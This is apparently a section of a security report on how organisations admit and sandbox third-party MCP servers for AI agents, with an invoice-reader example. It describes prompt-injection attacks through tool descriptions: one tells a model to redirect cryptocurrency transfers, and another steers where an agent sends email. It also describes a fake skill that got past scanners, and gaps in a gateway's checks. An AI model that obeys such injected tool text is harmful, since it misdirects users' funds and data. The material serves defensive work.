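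A reviewer can see that a skill will fetch code later and can refuse it for that reason alone, even if the code doesn't yet exist to inspect. A less drastic rule would require fixed versions and hashes for everything a skill downloads, so that the machine could reject anything the reviewer hadn't seen. Few skills are ready for such a rule, because only 1.4% have a field for dependencies. Neither rule covers a skill that consults a live service for information, as `money-radar` did for its product list.

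## How do organisations admit and run third-party tools?

A company has to decide for itself whether a particular tool may access its invoices, because no registry or scanner can make that decision. Several organisations now publish advice on how to decide. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency, covers topics from code audits to network scans. *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025), from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, covers server discovery, sandboxing, approval workflows and human oversight. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, requires company allow-lists, signed packages and provenance checks. The EU's institutions have less guidance to draw on. In August 2026, the newest item in CERT-EU's *Security guidance* was a year old and covered generative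 AI in general.

### From inventory to removal

Combining this advice with ordinary software practice gives a sequence of nine steps.

| Step | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every server its agents use, with its version, owner and patch history |
| Request | Has an employee name the tool, the task and the data it needs |
| Review | Checks the publisher, the code, the tool definitions and the permissions |
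| Internal catalogue | Adds the approved server to a list and blocks connections to any other |
| Pinned deployment | Installs exactly the release that the reviewer examined |
| Restricted execution | Limits the files, credentials and network addresses the server can reach |
| Monitoring | Logs each call with its arguments and the identity behind it |
| Renewed approval | Sends the tool back to review when its release, definition or permissions change |
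| Removal | Deletes the server and its configuration entries, and revokes its credentials |

To inventory servers, the NSA recommends regularly scanning the network for unauthorised ones. But a local server usually communicates with its host through standard input and output rather than a network port, so a scan won't find it. The organisation also has to check the configuration files on its employees' laptops. Google Cloud describes how these files determine which tools and outside services a coding agent connects to. Some of them are stored in project folders, so a developer can add a new server by copying someone else's project.

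The NSA advises organisations that have a code-audit process to apply the strictest version of that process to MCP servers. It also advises choosing projects with active maintainers, because many popular servers no longer have any.

Pinning a release works only if the host checks what it installs. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned commit of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it. An organisation can avoid relying on the host by hashing the installed files itself.

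Existing products seem to support renewed approval less than any other step. The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities without anyone approving them, which is consistent with Ameur and colleagues' tests of host applications and development kits.

The NSA reports that many MCP implementations have no authentication and that many keep minimal logs or none, but it gives no figures for how many organisations follow its advice. Sophos, which sells security products, says in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that most agent programs come with some kind of sandbox, but users often have to turn it on.

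CodiLime's *Notes on Five Eyes agentic AI guidance* describes how the company applied advice from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries to its own agents, which operate live network equipment through MCP. The advice states what each control should achieve, but CodiLime's engineers had to work out how to build it.

### Gateways

A gateway is a program between the host and its servers that inspects the messages passing in both directions. It lets an organisation enforce one set of rules for many hosts. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, sets the order of checks for each call:

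1. If the tool is on the deny-list, refuse the call.
2. If there is an allow-list and the tool isn't on it, refuse the call.
3. If the tool is marked as sensitive, ask for approval, and refuse the call without it.
4. If the agent has used up its allowance, refuse the call. The default limit is 100 calls in five minutes.
5. Otherwise, forward the call.

The gateway records every decision. It also scans each result for injected instructions, leaked credentials, personal data and web addresses that might carry data out, and by default blocks a result that contains any of these.

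Several details could surprise an administrator. An empty allow-list permits every tool. The allow-list contains only tool names, so a `read_invoice` from the wrong server would pass that check. A separate scanner flags any tool whose name is within two character changes of a tool on another server. It would catch the copied name, but it would also flag two legitimate servers that both offer `search`. Approval comes before the call-limit check, so an agent stuck in a loop could keep sending requests to the approver after reaching its limit. Because email addresses count as personal data, the default settings would block an invoice reader that returned a supplier's email address.

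The draft also treats changed descriptions inconsistently. Its rug-pull check rates any change to a description as critical, while its drift detector rates the same change as informational. Since tool poisoning happens in descriptions, an organisation should act on the rug-pull check. The draft also requires every component to refuse when something goes wrong, but the gateway returns an empty list if the vulnerability database is unreachable. That looks the same as a clean result unless somebody reads the error log.

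Microsoft does not report how many attacks the gateway stops or how much delay it adds. The NSA considers such gateways immature and advises caution, especially with sensitive data. A gateway reads everything that passes through it, so an attacker who broke into it would see the traffic of every connected agent.

A gateway also inspects only the messages that pass through it, so it can't detect a local server opening a file or contacting another machine by itself. The fake cryptocurrency servers on GitHub, for example, installed malware as soon as the host started them. Stopping such actions requires limits on what the server's process can do.

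### A sandbox with permissions for each server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission system of Android phones to MCP servers. Each server has a manifest that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user narrows each capability to something specific, such as one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't have to change.

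The researchers had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their source code, for about 17 cents each. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results, and 74% didn't reply. Of the 21 developers who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% is a rough estimate. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 28 of the generated ones matched exactly. Most errors in the other 20 were missing capabilities, which can make a tool fail but don't give it unnecessary access.

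Bühler and colleagues tested the sandbox on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight attacks, partly stopped one and missed five. It blocked a maps server that secretly switched to the attacker's address. It couldn't stop a time server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfer went through another server that had permission to make it. It also missed a database attack that used only access the server legitimately needed.

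The sandbox added between 0.09 and 0.43 seconds to a server's start-up and less than a millisecond to each operation. An agent's user would hardly notice either delay. The start-up times exclude downloading and installing the package.

AgentBound installs the package inside the container before it restricts the network, so a malicious installation script could send out any files the container already holds. An organisation can avoid this by building the container image beforehand, on a machine without company data. AgentBound also converts permitted web addresses to IP addresses at start-up. Many websites share IP addresses, so the container may be able to reach sites the user did not approve.

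Checking permissions for each call has similar limits. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) evaluates such checks, partly with real third-party servers. Strict permissions sometimes blocked legitimate variations in a call's arguments. The checks also couldn't detect sensitive text sent as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination, which is how Aun and colleagues' signed tools leaked data.

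### Where defences cluster

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns 49 attacks to the part of an MCP system that could stop each one earliest, then assesses which attacks each of 13 existing defences could detect, block or limit. For each part, the table gives the coverage of the best single defence and the average of all 13.

| Part of the system | Attacks | Best defence | Average |
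|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% | 26% |
| Server | 6 | 50% | 24% |
| Model | 9 | 44% | 16% |
| Host | 13 | 38% | 14% |
| Client | 11 | 36% | 12% |
| Network connection | 4 | 50% | 8% |

These percentages describe what each defence is designed to do, not how often it succeeds. Some are also unreliable. The paper's detailed table lists 11 of the 13 defences as covering tool poisoning, which it counts as a registry attack, so at most two defences could lack registry coverage, yet its summary shows four with none. The text also describes the supply chain as one of the best-protected parts in one passage and as underdefended in another.

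The low figures for the host are still plausible, because many of the defences are scanners that examine tools before anyone runs them. The host accounts for 13 of the attacks, more than any other part, and the best defence covers only five of them. A company that already scans its tools would therefore probably gain more from limiting what the host lets those tools do than from buying a second scanner. Rostamzadeh and colleagues likewise recommend stronger policy checks, narrower permissions and better records in the host. They also found only two defences that protect the model's choice of tool, which is where provider misbinding occurs.

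### Admitting an invoice reader

Suppose a finance team asks for the invoice reader, which its developer offers both as a package and as a hosted service. A reviewer might make these decisions:

| Decision | Local package | Remote service |
|---|---|---|
| What to check | The publisher's own site names the package, its provenance names the expected repository, and the code and definitions contain nothing suspicious | The publisher's own site gives the address, and the contract states who runs the service, where it stores invoices and when it deletes them |
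| What to refuse | The `delete_invoice` tool, and any start command that fetches the newest release | The `delete_invoice` tool, access to the mailbox or accounting system, and keys that don't expire |
| Which data to allow | Read-only access to one folder of incoming invoices | One invoice per call |
| Which destinations to allow | None | The service's own address |
| When to review again | A new release, a changed definition or a request for network access | A changed definition, address, owner or contract, and every six months in any case |

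The reviewer should approve the local package and reject the remote service unless the team has a good reason to need it. The NSA advises using a local server for private data, and invoices contain prices and bank details. With the local package, the company can read the code, pin the release and its dependencies, and block its network access. With the remote service, the company can control what it sends but not what happens afterwards, so it has to rely on the contract for much of the assurance a code review would give. It should send the service only invoices it would be willing to email to the operator. The six-monthly review is necessary because the operator can replace the program without any visible change.

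Scanned invoices are harder to process locally because the tool needs text recognition to read them. The company could add a text-recognition program to the container without opening network access. If it has to use an online service instead, it should assume that everything in the folder may reach that service, and keep only invoices in the folder.

Some updates need only a partial review. If release 1.4 fixes how the tool reads dates and leaves its definition and permissions unchanged, a reviewer can approve it after comparing the code with release 1.3. If it instead needs network access to "improve accuracy", the reviewer should do a full review, because the company approved the tool on the assumption that it couldn't send data out.

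Neither option ensures that the tool's answers are correct. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call it data tampering when an attacker changes data but keeps it in a valid format. A malicious invoice-reading tool could report a $4,900 bill as $9,400 without using the network. The agent that reads invoices therefore shouldn't be able to pay them. The payment system can compare each total with the original order, and a person can check any that don't match.

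The agent also shouldn't have an email tool, because a poisoned description in the invoice reader could influence where the agent sends messages, as in Invariant Labs' second experiment. Running the invoice reader in a container wouldn't prevent this.

### What approval costs

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, warns that agent security involves trade-offs with usability. In an admission process, the most obvious drawback is delay. If its servers changed as often as those in Ameur and colleagues' sample, a company with 50 approved servers would face about 37 new releases a month. At half a day per review, these releases would occupy nearly one full-time employee, without counting new requests.

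Bühler and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per server to read the code and documentation and write a permission manifest by hand. Looking for hidden malicious code would take much longer. A company can save time by reviewing only the differences between releases and skipping releases it doesn't need.

However, skipping releases can leave a known flaw in place. The NSA cites MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, which had a flaw that let attackers run their own code. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, but a company that had pinned an earlier version would still have the flaw. Security fixes therefore need a faster review, with a reviewer available the same day. The company also needs the inventory to find which machines run the flawed version so that it can replace it.

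A slow approval process also encourages people to bypass it. A developer facing a three-week wait for an invoice reader can install one on a laptop in a minute, and the company then has a server that it hasn't reviewed, pinned or sandboxed. Blocking unapproved servers in the host's settings helps only with hosts that the company manages. Blocking probably works better when combined with quick decisions on low-risk tools and a catalogue that already contains what most people need.

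### Allow-lists or open discovery?

With a strict allow-list, agents can use only tools that somebody has approved. The alternative is open discovery, in which agents may find and use any tool but have to run it under tight limits.

The best argument for open discovery is that limits on what a tool can do apply to every call, whereas reviewers check the tool only once. A reviewer can miss a hidden condition in the code, and a remote server can change the day after its approval. A sandbox still restricts a local tool that hides a condition or changes after approval, and in AgentBound's tests it added almost no overhead. Open discovery also lets people use tens of thousands of servers, more than any company could review.

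Someone has to decide what each server is allowed to do. In Bühler and colleagues' sample, 83.1% of the generated manifests included outgoing network access and 74.1% included reading files. At least 57% therefore included both, which is enough for a malicious server to steal a file. An honest server can request the same permissions as a malicious one, so a user who sees only the request can't tell them apart. A large part of a review is finding out which folder and which address the task requires.

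Limits also do little about attacks that work through a tool's description, and automatic scanning can't be relied on to catch them. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company AIR built a harmless fake skill that got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. By AIR's own count, the skill reached 26,000 agents. The test shows that an agent free to install whatever passes a scan can end up with a skill that no person has examined.

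The allow-list is the better choice for agents that have confidential data or can spend money, and the approved tools should still run under limits. Open discovery makes sense where there is little to steal. A company could use both approaches by grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, as the NSA suggests. For example, a finance employee could try any invoice reader in a disposable container with invented invoices and no company credentials, then request a review of the one that works best.
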